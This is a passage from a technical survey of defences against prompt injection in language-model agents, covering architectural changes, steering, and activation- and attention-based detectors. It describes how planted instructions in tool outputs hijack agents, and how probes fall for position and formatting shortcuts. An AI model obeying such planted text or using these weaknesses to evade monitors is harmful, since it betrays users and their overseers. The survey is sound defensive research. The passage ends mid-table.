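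*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares this kind of separation to a processor feature that prevents memory marked as data from running as code. The comparison describes a goal that ASIDE does not reach, because a language model must still read rotated text to summarise it, and nothing in the architecture stops that text from influencing the next action.

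Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and restrict attention itself. They add a number to the attention score between two tokens according to their sources:

score(i, j) = q_i·k_j / √d_k + B(r_i, r_j)

The first term is the usual score, which depends on content. The second is strongly negative when a token from the user or the assistant attends to untrusted text. A value of −5 would reduce the untrusted token's weight relative to a trusted one by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Almost no attacks on the modified models succeeded on four test sets. A judge preferred the modified models' answers to the original model's about half the time, which indicates similar quality.

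That comparison used general questions, not documents with restricted attention. In the attack training examples, only the injected words had the untrusted label, while the surrounding document had the same label as the user's text. A real application usually cannot identify which sentence of an email is the attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest labelling all untrusted external content this way, which would also limit how the model attends to the meeting proposal that the user wants summarised.

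### When a secure model drops the content

A translator should translate "forward this to your manager" without forwarding anything. A model that leaves the sentence out has resisted the instruction but produced a wrong translation. Attack success rates count both this omission and a correct translation as successes for the defence. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,168 tests that distinguish the two. In one, the model must list the universities in a document, and the injected text is a question about which state another university is in. A model that answers with the state has executed the instruction. One that adds the university to its list has processed the sentence as data, and one that does neither has ignored it. Other tests involve counting, translation and editing.

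The results for Llama-3.1-8B show that defences can achieve security in very different ways. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers to the user's instruction over answers to the injected one, while DefensiveTokens adds specially trained tokens to the input.

| Defence | Executed | Ignored | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Added vectors (Wu and colleagues) | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
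| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

The rows need not add up to 100%, because a model can both process and obey a sentence, and some answers fit no category. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look almost equally secure, but DefensiveTokens makes the model ignore the injected text about twice as often. ASIDE prevents most executions but also lowers the share of sentences the model processes correctly. Its rotation makes the source easier to recognise, but the model has not fully learned to use data without obeying it.

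The same problem appears with tools, where an attack success rate of zero can hide a substantial loss of information. In 252 agent scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, but they ignored the injected content in 46.8% and 32.9% of cases, respectively.

How much loss is acceptable depends on the application. Hermon and colleagues compare the cost of dropping a harmless sentence, C_fid, with the cost of a hijack, C_sec. If a system must either keep or drop a suspicious sentence, dropping it is better when the probability of an attack exceeds

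C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

If a hijacked payment would do 99 times as much harm as a lost sentence, the threshold is 1%. For a translator with no tools, losing a sentence might do nine times as much harm as obeying one, and the threshold would be 90%. One fixed steering strength is unlikely to suit both.

Better training can reduce the conflict. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model to prefer processing a sentence to ignoring it, and ignoring it to executing it. On editing tasks, which they had left out of this training, correct processing rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, while execution fell from 1.1% to 0.7%. At least some of the suppression therefore came from what developers had rewarded and was not necessary for security. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, so the result does not show whether the improvement would hold against an adaptive attacker.

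### What a working edit reveals about the cause

Russinovich accepted an edit only if it passed two tests. Subtracting the direction from the model's activations had to reduce compliance, and adding it had to increase compliance while leaving the model able to act normally. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%, while random directions never raised it, so general damage to the model cannot easily explain the increase. Four models passed both tests. The fifth already obeyed every attack, so its compliance could not rise.

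Such a direction can control compliance without representing the property that researchers have in mind. Russinovich found two directions that separated attacks cleanly but did not steer the models. A direction that distinguishes user text from tool text helped to control gpt-oss-20b but had no such link to compliance in Qwen3-30B. Role confusion may therefore be an important cause of compliance in one model and a minor one in another, even when the same attack succeeds against both. A strong edit may also act through pathways that the model does not normally use, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

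Different attacks on the same model may also need different repairs. CounterSteer stops most attempts to make an agent call the attacker's tool, but it only partly prevents an attacker from changing an argument in a call the user requested. Russinovich could read the model's decision to use the attacker's value from the activations only as the model wrote the argument, and steering at that point did not remove it. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, achieved a fall from 88.2% to 12.4% on planted arguments. Their test used short synthetic prompts, whereas several of Russinovich's models reason at length before they act, which may give the planted value more chances to enter the call. Until someone runs both edits on the same models and tasks, we won't know whether they act on the same cause.

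## Detectors that read activations and attention

Several of the repairs in the previous section depend on a probe to raise an alarm. Since 2024, researchers have proposed detectors that could do this. They differ in what they read and in how much of the conversation the model has processed when they read it. In all the main designs, a positive label means that the model has been exposed to a planted instruction, not that it has obeyed or will obey it, so an alarm is only a reason to check the input.

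### Comparing the model before and after it reads

Instructions vary so much in form that it is hard to write down a definition of one. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, avoided this problem by measuring how a model reacts to a text. Their detector, TaskTracker, runs the model twice, first on the user's task alone and then on the task together with the external text. Both times, the prompt ends with an unfinished sentence in which the model would list the requests it is about to carry out. TaskTracker takes the activation of the last token from each run, at the same layer, and subtracts:

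Δ = h_after − h_before

A logistic regression then turns Δ into a probability that the text contains an injected task.

The subtraction removes whatever the user's request contributes to both activations. In the toy model from the first section, the activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) after a clean email and (1.5, −0.5, 1.0) after one with a planted command. If the user's task alone gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), then Δ is (0.1, 0, 0) for the clean email and (1.1, −1.0, 0.5) for the attack. Suppose a different user request adds 1 to the first entry in every run. The clean email then gives (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the first section's probe raises a false alarm with a score of 0.65, but Δ is still (0.1, 0, 0).

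The researchers built more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with paragraphs of text and inserting a second task into some of the paragraphs. The inserted tasks in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions, while those in the test data included jailbreaks and malicious requests. On each of six models, AUROC was at least 0.99 at the best layer but only 0.62 to 0.83 at the first layer they tested.

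A harder test compared clean paragraphs that mentioned a question in passing with attacked paragraphs that asked the model the same question. In the smallest model, AUROC was 0.58 at layer 7 but 0.997 at layer 23, so the later layers distinguished asking a question from mentioning it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also found similar detection scores for injections that the model carried out and those it ignored, which is consistent with the scores measuring exposure to an injection. But the signal also seems to depend partly on how the prompt tells the model to treat the text. The researchers asked a model to summarise logs of ChatGPT conversations, which are full of instructions that nobody had planted, and measured how far its state moved from the user's task. The average distance was 1.15 when the prompt only said that the text was a conversation. It fell to 0.54, about the same as for ordinary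 clean text, when the prompt firmly told the model to ignore any instructions inside. The researchers say it is still unclear what the activations capture.

### Watching attention leave the user's request

The attention part of each layer has several heads that work in parallel. At each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) looked at the weights of the last input token. They found that some heads gave much of their weight to the user's or developer's instruction on clean inputs, but shifted it to the injected instruction on attacked inputs.

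To find these heads, the researchers generated 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a simple attack attached. They kept a head if

μ_clean − kσ_clean > μ_attack + kσ_attack

μ is the head's average attention to the instruction, σ is the standard deviation, and k is 4. A head that averages 0.60 on clean inputs and 0.10 on attacked ones, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.02, passes because 0.60 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.40 is greater than 0.10 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.18. If both standard deviations were 0.10, it would fail. The focus score is the average attention to the instruction across the heads that pass, and the detector raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. In Llama-3-8B, only about 0.3% of heads passed, but averaging over them gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads.

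On two collections of short prompts, AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for five models. The attack types that succeeded most often also drew the most attention away from the instruction, so the focus score may carry some information about whether a model obeys an injection, although the labels record only whether one was present.

The method did much worse on agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the same five models on tool outputs from AgentDojo and found an average AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. In Llama-3-8B, focus scores for clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped. Kawasaki and Lee attribute this to the long, structured tool outputs, which resemble neither the 30 sentences nor the original test prompts.

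Kawasaki and Lee then replaced the plain average with AttnDA, a classifier that uses every head and gives it the weight

w = (μ_attack − μ_clean) / (v_clean + v_attack)

where v is the variance of the head's score. (A small correction keeps the denominator away from zero.) Heads that separate the two classes reliably therefore count for more, and a head can count in either direction. This mattered on AgentDojo, where about 42% of the heads in the smallest model paid relatively more attention to the user's request during an attack. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all such heads.

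With AgentDojo examples in its training data, AttnDA scored 0.94 on held-out examples, compared with 0.62 for Attention Tracker. Without those training examples, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65. There were only 51 AgentDojo samples, and the 95% interval around 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00. The gap still suggests that a team would need training examples from its own kind of agent before it could rely on an attention-based detector.

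### Looking for an instruction in the document alone

Two later detectors check only whether a document contains an instruction, without considering the user's task. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstructDetector, which gives the document to Llama-3.1-8B and extracts the last token's activation and a gradient from the model's middle layers. The gradient measures how small changes to the attention weights would affect the probability of the reply "Sure", a typical response to an instruction. A small neural network combines the activation and gradient to classify the document.

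The researchers trained the detector on only 200 Wikipedia articles, half of them with an instruction inserted. Accuracy was 99.60% on new examples of this type and 96.90% on news articles with instructions from another collection. Most of the performance comes from the activation. Without the gradient, accuracy was 99.30% and 96.20%, and omitting it saves a backward pass through the model.

In a separate test, Wen, Wang and colleagues removed every flagged document and ran the remaining attacks against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Attack success fell from 33.57% to 0.12%, although a detector that flagged every document would reduce it to zero.

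PIShield (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a simpler detector. It puts the document in a user message, with a generic system message, and feeds the last token's activation to a logistic regression. The researchers trained one classifier per layer on 20,000 examples, half clean and half with inserted instructions. They held out a fifth of the examples and kept the layer that did best on them. The training texts ranged from short passages to documents of 10,000 words.

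That range probably helps explain PIShield's advantage on long documents. In two collections of clean long texts, PIShield wrongly flagged 2% and 0% of the texts, while TaskTracker flagged 86% and 71%, and Attention Tracker flagged 99% and 98%. Zou and colleagues also argue that a before-and-after comparison can miss a planted command about the user's own question, such as one that dictates a false answer. TaskTracker missed 22% and 34% of such attacks in the long texts, while PIShield missed 0% and 2%.

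Across all the tests, PIShield had an average false-positive rate of 0.5% and missed 1.4% of attacks. If one tool output in a thousand contained an attack, a detector with these rates would still raise about five false alarms for every attack it caught.

InstructDetector and PIShield don't receive the user's request, so they can't distinguish a planted command from steps the user asked the agent to follow.

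### Probing agents over many steps

An agent reads several tool outputs during a task, and any of them may contain an attack. In the largest study of detection in this setting, Dong and colleagues ran eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, through AgentDojo. They combined four applications, four system messages and six attack templates into 92 valid settings and planned 61,608 runs for each model except the largest, Kimi-K3, which had 14,796.

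Before each of the agent's replies, a linear probe read the activation near the marker that opens the agent's turn. As in Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes, the label covers only the latest tool output, so it returns to 0 when the agent reads a clean output, even though the injected text is still in the context.

The researchers trained the probe on eight settings and tested it on 16 others with new applications, system messages and attack templates. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The probe's scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test data to choose each model's best layer. The paper gives Kimi-K3's score as 0.977 in the main text but 0.960 in an appendix. Kale and Vishwanath have shown that such scores can come partly from shortcuts in the data.

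The best layer ranged from the second of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to the 92nd of 93 in Kimi-K3. The early peak in Qwen3.5-9B is far from the late layers where Wen, Liu and colleagues could change compliance by patching. The signal weakens as the agent acts. In Qwen3-8B, the best AUROC fell from 0.976 before the reply to 0.935 after the reasoning and 0.794 after the tool call.

Other tests examined how well a probe transfers:

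- Trained on a single setting, the probe for the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 still reached 0.944, compared with 0.949 for all eight settings.
- A Qwen3-8B probe trained on English runs scored 0.940 on Chinese ones, and one trained on Chinese runs scored 0.953 on English ones.
- On tasks from InjecAgent and AgentDyn, which were not in its training data, the Qwen3-8B probe scored 0.965.

Kawasaki and Lee also trained a classifier on activations from AgentDojo, but it scored only 0.55 on InjecAgent. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference from the last result, since they had fewer than 51 examples, while Dong and colleagues needed about 256 to reach 0.909 on their own test. Kawasaki and Lee also read only the final layer, where Wen, Wang and colleagues had found detection to be less reliable than in the middle layers.

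The team also tested attacks that another language model had rewritten until they hijacked the agent. The probes detected these with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in both models tested, but the rewriting was not designed to evade the probes.

### Exposure, outcome and the model's own account

To compare exposure with compliance directly, the researchers trained some Qwen3-8B probes to detect immediate exposure and others to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed. The exposure probes reached 0.976 on the strictest test, while the success probes reached between 0.825 and 0.891 across the tests. Eventual success is harder to predict from one activation because it also depends on steps the agent has yet to take. The model may therefore still have a clear internal sign of compliance at the moment it decides, despite the lower scores.

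The signal exists before instruction training, as Wen, Liu and colleagues found with Qwen3-4B. Probes on the pretrained versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.964 and 0.945. Dong and colleagues call the failure to turn this signal into safe behaviour a knowledge–action gap.

To examine the gap in the 634 Qwen3-8B turns mentioned earlier, researchers had GPT-5.4 read the model's reasoning and next action. In 47% of the turns, the model recognised the risk but did not defend against it. In 31%, its reasoning did not consider the risk at all. In the remaining 22%, the model decided to resist and acted accordingly, and the attack ultimately failed 92.9% of the time.

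To find out what the probes were detecting, the team also started the model's reasoning with a question that had two opposite answers, such as whether a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, and measured the probability the model gave each answer. They repeated this for 128 possible explanations and ranked them by how closely the answers followed both the probe's scores and the true exposure labels.

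No model's top explanation was the general statement that an injection risk is present. For Qwen3-8B, it was that a tool output contained a directive. The model's answers to that one question predicted exposure with an AUROC of 0.947, not far below the trained probe. In the three models hijacked least often, the top explanations concerned whether injected text was influencing the planned response. This might mean that resistant models connect the signal to their next action, but it is a correlation across eight models, and the models' answers may not reveal what causes their behaviour.

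### Adding a reminder when the probe raises an alarm

If models have the information but fail to use it, prompting them to reason about it might help. Dong and colleagues built a defence that runs the probe before each reply. When the probability of exposure exceeds 0.5, it begins the model's reasoning with a short reminder that the model has just read untrusted content, must not carry out tasks from it and should return to the user's request. The reminder stays active for the next three turns.

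They tested it on eight difficult settings in the banking and travel applications, which the probes had not seen in training. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the share of clean tasks the agent completed.

| Model | No defence | Reminder in every tool output | Reasoning reminder at every turn | Reasoning reminder after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
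| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% / 50.7% | 8.5% / 47.9% | 2.3% / 29.2% | 3.2% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% / 91.4% | 0.0% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 91.1% | 0.0% / 91.8% |

The reasoning reminder stops about as many attacks with the probe as without it, so the security comes from the reminder. The probe keeps the reminder out of most harmless turns, which raises the share of completed clean tasks by 0.7 to 20.8 percentage points. For the two largest models in the table, a plain reminder in every tool output worked almost as well and needed no access to activations.

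The reminder sometimes fails even when the probe detects the attack. In 108 of 4,260 defended runs across several thresholds, the probe raised an alarm and the reminder appeared, but the attack still succeeded. In one of these runs, the model correctly restated the user's request for a restaurant in its reasoning and listed the relevant details there, then sent an email for the attacker.

### The designs compared

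The 2024 rows are history. Their models are several generations old, and later tests on long documents and agents have overtaken their headline figures.

| Detector | Study | Models | Test data | Headline result | Positive label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Six, from Phi-3 3.8B to Llama-3 70B | Questions paired with paragraphs | AUROC of at least 0.99 | Exposure |
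| Attention Tracker | Hung and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Five, 1.5 to 9 billion parameters | Two collections of short prompts | AUROC 0.97–1.00 | Exposure |
| InstructDetector | Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B in the main tests | Wikipedia and news articles | Accuracy 99.60% on familiar data, 96.90% on the least familiar | Exposure |
| PIShield | Zou and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B by default | Six clean and eight attacked collections | 0.5% false positives, 1.4% missed attacks | Exposure |
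| AttnDA | Kawasaki and Lee, 2026 | The same five as Attention Tracker | AgentDojo, banking and Slack | AUROC 0.94 with AgentDojo training data, 0.62–0.65 without | Exposure |
| Linear probes | Dong and colleagues, 2026 | Eight, 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters | AgentDojo, 16 unseen settings | AUROC 0.934–0.979 | Exposure |

Readers cannot rank the detectors by their headline figures, because the studies used different data and measures. For InstructDetector and PIShield, exposure means that the document contains an instruction, and for the others it means that the input contains an attack. The two definitions coincide in the training data, because the researchers usually created positive examples by inserting instructions. However, a real document that contains only legitimate instructions meets the first definition but not the second. Unlike most of the detectors, the probes that Lu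 and colleagues use to steer multimodal models distinguish following the user from following the attacker.

### Activations or a separate text classifier

The usual alternative is a second model that reads only the text. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. One converts the first token's final activation into two scores, one for clean text and one for attacked text. The other has a language model answer yes or no and compares the scores of the two words. Both classifiers compute their own activations rather than reading the agent's, and in this design they receive only the document.

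A probe on the agent can take much less compute than a separate detector because the agent has to process the tool output anyway. A linear probe on one layer of gpt-oss-20b adds 2,880 multiplications per check. The probes of Dong and colleagues get this saving in full, but other designs get less of it. TaskTracker normally needs two extra passes with its special prompt, one of them short. InstructDetector and PIShield process the document separately, so they need little compute compared with a detector that writes out an answer, but they do not reuse the agent's computation.

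Attention weights are also available during the agent's normal computation, but common software has to store far more data to expose them. Kawasaki and Lee found that exposing them for an input of 2,048 tokens raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while a classifier on activations needed 2.2 gigabytes. Since the detector uses only the last token's attention weights, better software could reduce the memory needed.

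The agent's activations reflect the whole conversation. A sentence such as "send this to the accountant" may be an attack in one conversation and part of the user's request in another, and a classifier that reads only the document cannot tell which. The activations may also track what the agent can understand. An instruction in an obscure encoding matters only if the agent can decode it, and a separate classifier may be better or worse at decoding it than the agent.

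Whether these advantages improve detection depends on the training data. On the public test set of Abdelnabi and colleagues, TaskTracker scored 0.996, ahead of two text classifiers at 0.974 and 0.988. On a harder private set with long documents, code and several languages, TaskTracker scored 0.934. The better text classifier scored 0.959, but its training data resembled the test set. After retraining on the same data as that classifier, TaskTracker scored 0.989.

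All these detectors need access to a model's internals. A team that runs an open model has this access, but a customer of a closed model usually sees only its output text. That customer can run a small open model alongside the closed one and probe the open model instead. InstructDetector protected GPT-3.5-Turbo this way, and a Qwen3-8B probe detected exposure in other models' AgentDojo runs about as well as probes on those models did.

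This substitute can detect exposure because exposure is a property of the input, but the small model's activations cannot directly show whether the closed model is about to comply. Someone also has to run the second model over the whole conversation, which gives up the saving from reused computation. Even a team with full access has to plan for updates, because new training changes the activations that a probe reads. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test whether their probes still work after further fine-tuning, and they suggest keeping a stable, possibly smaller model for detection while the main model changes.

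## What the detectors have learned

On AgentDojo, Dong and colleagues could separate moments just after an injection from other moments with an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979. In October 2026, Kale and Vishwanath came close to that without looking inside a model. Their baseline, a logistic regression on seven numbers about the conversation, scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Four of the numbers describe how far the conversation has got: the step, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three measure the length of the whole prompt, of the newest tool output, and of all tool outputs so far.

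A detector that uses only position and length can pick out injections because researchers take the negative examples from other moments in the same attacked runs, before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on to something ordinary. AgentDojo plants its injections in data that the agent has to open, so they arrive at predictable steps, and they usually make the tool output longer. The four position numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86, and adding the lengths raised the score further. Standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the same test, but because position and length already predict so much, it is hard to tell whether a probe recognises injections or tracks the stage of the conversation.

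A probe can do well on new data and still rely on position as a shortcut, a cue that happens to separate the training examples but has nothing to do with the property of interest. Dong and colleagues tested for shortcuts by comparing AUROC on the training data with AUROC on applications, attacks and system messages that the probe had never seen. The gap narrowed as the training set grew, which is decent evidence against shortcuts peculiar to the training settings. But position works as a cue in every AgentDojo application, so a probe that relies on it will do well in both training and testing, and the gap will stay small.

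### Five versions of one bill

To find out what the probes respond to, Kale and Vishwanath held the moment fixed and changed only the text. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. Just after the agent opens the file, it may have read any of the following:

- the real attack, a formatted block that poses as an important message from the user and asks for a transfer to the attacker
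- a plain-text attack, with the same request but no formatting around it
- the clean twin, which is the bill with no injection
- a harmless look-alike, with the same formatted block and signature, but containing a notice that a planning review has moved to Friday
- a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop

Only the first two should raise an alarm. The twin comes from a clean run of the same task, so it appears at the same point in the conversation as the attack. When the researchers replayed clean runs with the injection inserted, 85–89% of the resulting prompts matched the attacked ones token for token.

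Against twins, the seven-number baseline's AUROC fell to 0.65–0.75. The standard probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87, so they do detect part of the injection. Their false alarms were the larger problem. The table shows how often probes raised an alarm at the default threshold of 0.5, as medians over six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. For familiar applications, the probes were trained on other tasks in the same four applications. For new ones, they were trained on two of the four and tested on the other two.

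| What the agent has just read | Familiar: standard probe | Familiar: matched negatives | New: standard probe | New: matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack that the agent obeyed | 100% | 99% | 100% | 88% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

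A standard probe that flags an untouched bill is responding to when the agent opened it, and one that flags the notice about the planning review is responding to the formatting.

### Training with matched negatives

The columns for matched negatives show results after the researchers changed the training data. For every formatted attack, they added its clean twin and a harmless look-alike, both labelled as negatives. They also added the remaining moments of the clean runs, and plain-text attacks as positives so that formatting alone would not identify an attack. Only about 450 to 580 of the roughly 20,000 training moments per model were look-alikes. The training data included no harmless instructions, so the fall from 90% to 33% is an improvement on a kind of text the probe was not trained on.

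Each addition removed a different shortcut. With the classifier and layer held fixed, adding twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left those on look-alikes at 89%. Adding look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left those on twins at 37%. Clean moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than the same number of twins, so both the matched position and the extra harmless data matter.

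Part of the improvement came from using a more strongly regularised classifier, meaning one penalised more heavily for large weights during training. With the old data, this change alone reduced false alarms on twins from 80% to 59%. It also accounts for most of the increase in attacks caught. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the standard probe caught 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. The new classifier caught 91% with the old data and 95% with matched negatives.

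The remedy also works best on the formatting it was built around. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack templates, the retrained probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, against 11% for the original template. Trained on the old data, the same classifier flagged 92%. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a starker version of this limit in a text classifier, after adding 419 curated harmless prompts with security-related wording to its training data. False alarms on similar curated prompts fell from 48% to 0.1%, but on harmless prompts from public collections they stayed at 31%. Adding more curated prompts did not help. Training on prompts like those in the public collections might help, but Shire and Kim did not try it. Matched negatives seem to reduce false alarms caused by the resemblances a researcher has thought of, but real tool outputs will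 contain others.

In new applications, the retrained probes kept their low false-alarm rates but missed more attacks, and results varied widely between models. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean twins, the retrained probe caught 96% of attacks for Qwen3-8B but 31% for Qwen3.5-9B. For Gemma-4-31B, it caught 82%, compared with 30% for the standard probe. For both Nemotron models, it did slightly worse than the standard probe. Training on a third application made little difference.

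Some of these misses matter less because the agent did not obey the attack. For four of the six models, the agent had obeyed a much smaller share of the missed attacks than of the caught ones. For example, when the probe's threshold was set on the new application's traffic, Qwen3.5-9B had obeyed 8% of the attacks that the probe missed and 49% of those it caught.

The standard probe even does better in one realistic setting. If a team sets the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the new application, the standard probe catches 87% of successful attacks and the retrained one catches 74%. This threshold is higher than most clean twins' scores, so the position shortcut rarely causes a false alarm. Matched negatives are therefore most useful to a team that cannot calibrate on its own traffic, or whose traffic contains a lot of harmless text that looks like an attack.

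### A filter that only counts words

Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple text classifier, which weights the words and word pairs in the latest tool output without using activations. It learned the formatting shortcut too. When trained on the standard data, it flagged 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications. Training with matched negatives reduced this to 4%. The retrained classifier separated real attacks from their look-alikes as well as the probe did in familiar applications (AUROC 0.99 against 0.98) and better in new ones (0.99 against 0.92). AgentDojo's formatted attacks evidently share enough vocabulary for a detector to find them without a language model's activations.

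The probe did better than the word counter where vocabulary was less useful for detecting attacks. In new applications, at the default threshold, the probe flagged 58% of the plain-text attacks and the word counter flagged almost none. The word counter's threshold also transferred badly. When thresholds were set on the training applications, the word counter caught 38% of successful attacks in new applications and the probe caught 82%. When they were set on the new application's own traffic, the word counter caught 87% and the probe caught 74%. A team that can calibrate on its own traffic therefore has less reason to read activations, except that a probe saves computation.

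### Gibberish in a banner

The same problem takes a different form in agents that work from screenshots. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) replayed 80 recorded web tasks through the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after drawing a banner with a malicious instruction on one screenshot in each task. A linear probe separated these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

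They then changed what the banner said but kept its position, font and colour. The second column below compares each banner with clean screenshots. The third compares the malicious banner with the substitute. In the third column, a score of 0.5 means the probe cannot tell the two banners apart.

| Banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
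| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Random characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe reacted as strongly to gibberish as to an attack, so most of its 0.998 score reflects the presence of a banner with writing on it. It may still have responded to some of the meaning, since the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 90% of the paired screenshots. The samples are too small to settle this, with 20 test tasks and only five different harmless instructions, and the 95% interval around 0.489 runs from 0.33 to 0.65. The random characters also kept the attack's punctuation and capitalisation, which the probe could have used as a cue.

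Li and colleagues also tested injections in page text and tool outputs. Probes scored 0.705 on page text and 0.771 on tool outputs, while a baseline of four numbers scored a perfect 1.000. One of those numbers is how much longer the prompt is than its clean version, which is zero for every clean example by definition. A deployed monitor would have no clean version to compare with, so the perfect score is weaker evidence against the probes than it looks. Kale and Vishwanath's baseline is more worrying because its seven numbers are available in any live conversation. Li and colleagues also controlled for length by inserting harmless text about as long as the attack. The probes scored the harmless text higher than the attack in 70% of tasks for page text and 85% for tool outputs.

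### Attacks from an unfamiliar collection

A probe can also learn which dataset an example came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 105,000 examples from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests, injections and ordinary prompts. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe could label their examples correctly just by recognising the dataset. When training and test examples came from the same datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. This fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

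To look for the shortcuts, Fomin trained classifiers on the features of a sparse autoencoder and checked how each feature's weight changed when a dataset was missing:

r_j = min_i w_j(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j after training on all the datasets, and w_j(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8. If its weight never falls below 0.7, r_j is 0.88 and the feature probably reflects something common to many attacks. If leaving out one collection of emails changes the weight to −0.2, r_j is −0.25 and the feature was mostly a sign of that collection. By this test, between 28% and 44% of the most heavily weighted features were shortcuts. But as David and Fomin (2026) point out in *Prompted to Discriminate*, the earlier study found that these features did not cause the drop in AUROC. Reweighting the examples and other standard remedies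 did not close the gap either. Shortcuts are easy to find in such probes, but they only partly explain why the probes transfer poorly.

Experiments that edit the text give more direct evidence. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes for harmful requests, a related but different task. They kept the grammar of each request but replaced the dangerous content with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classed 63–92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When they rephrased the harmless requests, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. On the original test data, the probes were over 98% accurate, and a classifier based on word counts came close.

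One proposed improvement is to tell the model what the probe is meant to detect. Tillman (2025) called this prompted probing in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. David and Fomin examined which part of the instruction helps. They added a short text after the user's message, read the activation at the text's last token, and then discarded the text so that it could not affect the reply. They tested three open models, always on datasets absent from training.

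On Llama-3.1-8B, adding an unrelated fact or a request to read carefully did not raise the probe's AUROC. An instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised it by 3.8 points, and an instruction to classify it with the unexplained labels "A" or "B" raised it by 3.6. Classifying seems to make the activations easier to separate, whatever the labels mean. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught an average of 31% of attacks without any added text, 22% with "A" and "B", and 51% with the real labels. A monitor has to operate at some such threshold, and judging by AUROC alone, the choice of labels would have seemed unimportant. The real labels had a smaller advantage on Gemma-4-12B and almost none on Qwen3.5-9B.

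These experiments used chat messages, not agents' tool outputs, and none of the comparisons involved clean twins. David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself. It might just make better use of the same surface patterns.

### What false alarms cost

How much a shortcut costs depends on how rare attacks are. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, using Bayes' theorem:

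P(attack | alarm) = π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·f)

π is the share of inputs that are attacks, t is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate. For the detector in the first section's example, with t = 95% and f = 1%, a million tool outputs give the following results.

| Share of attacks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
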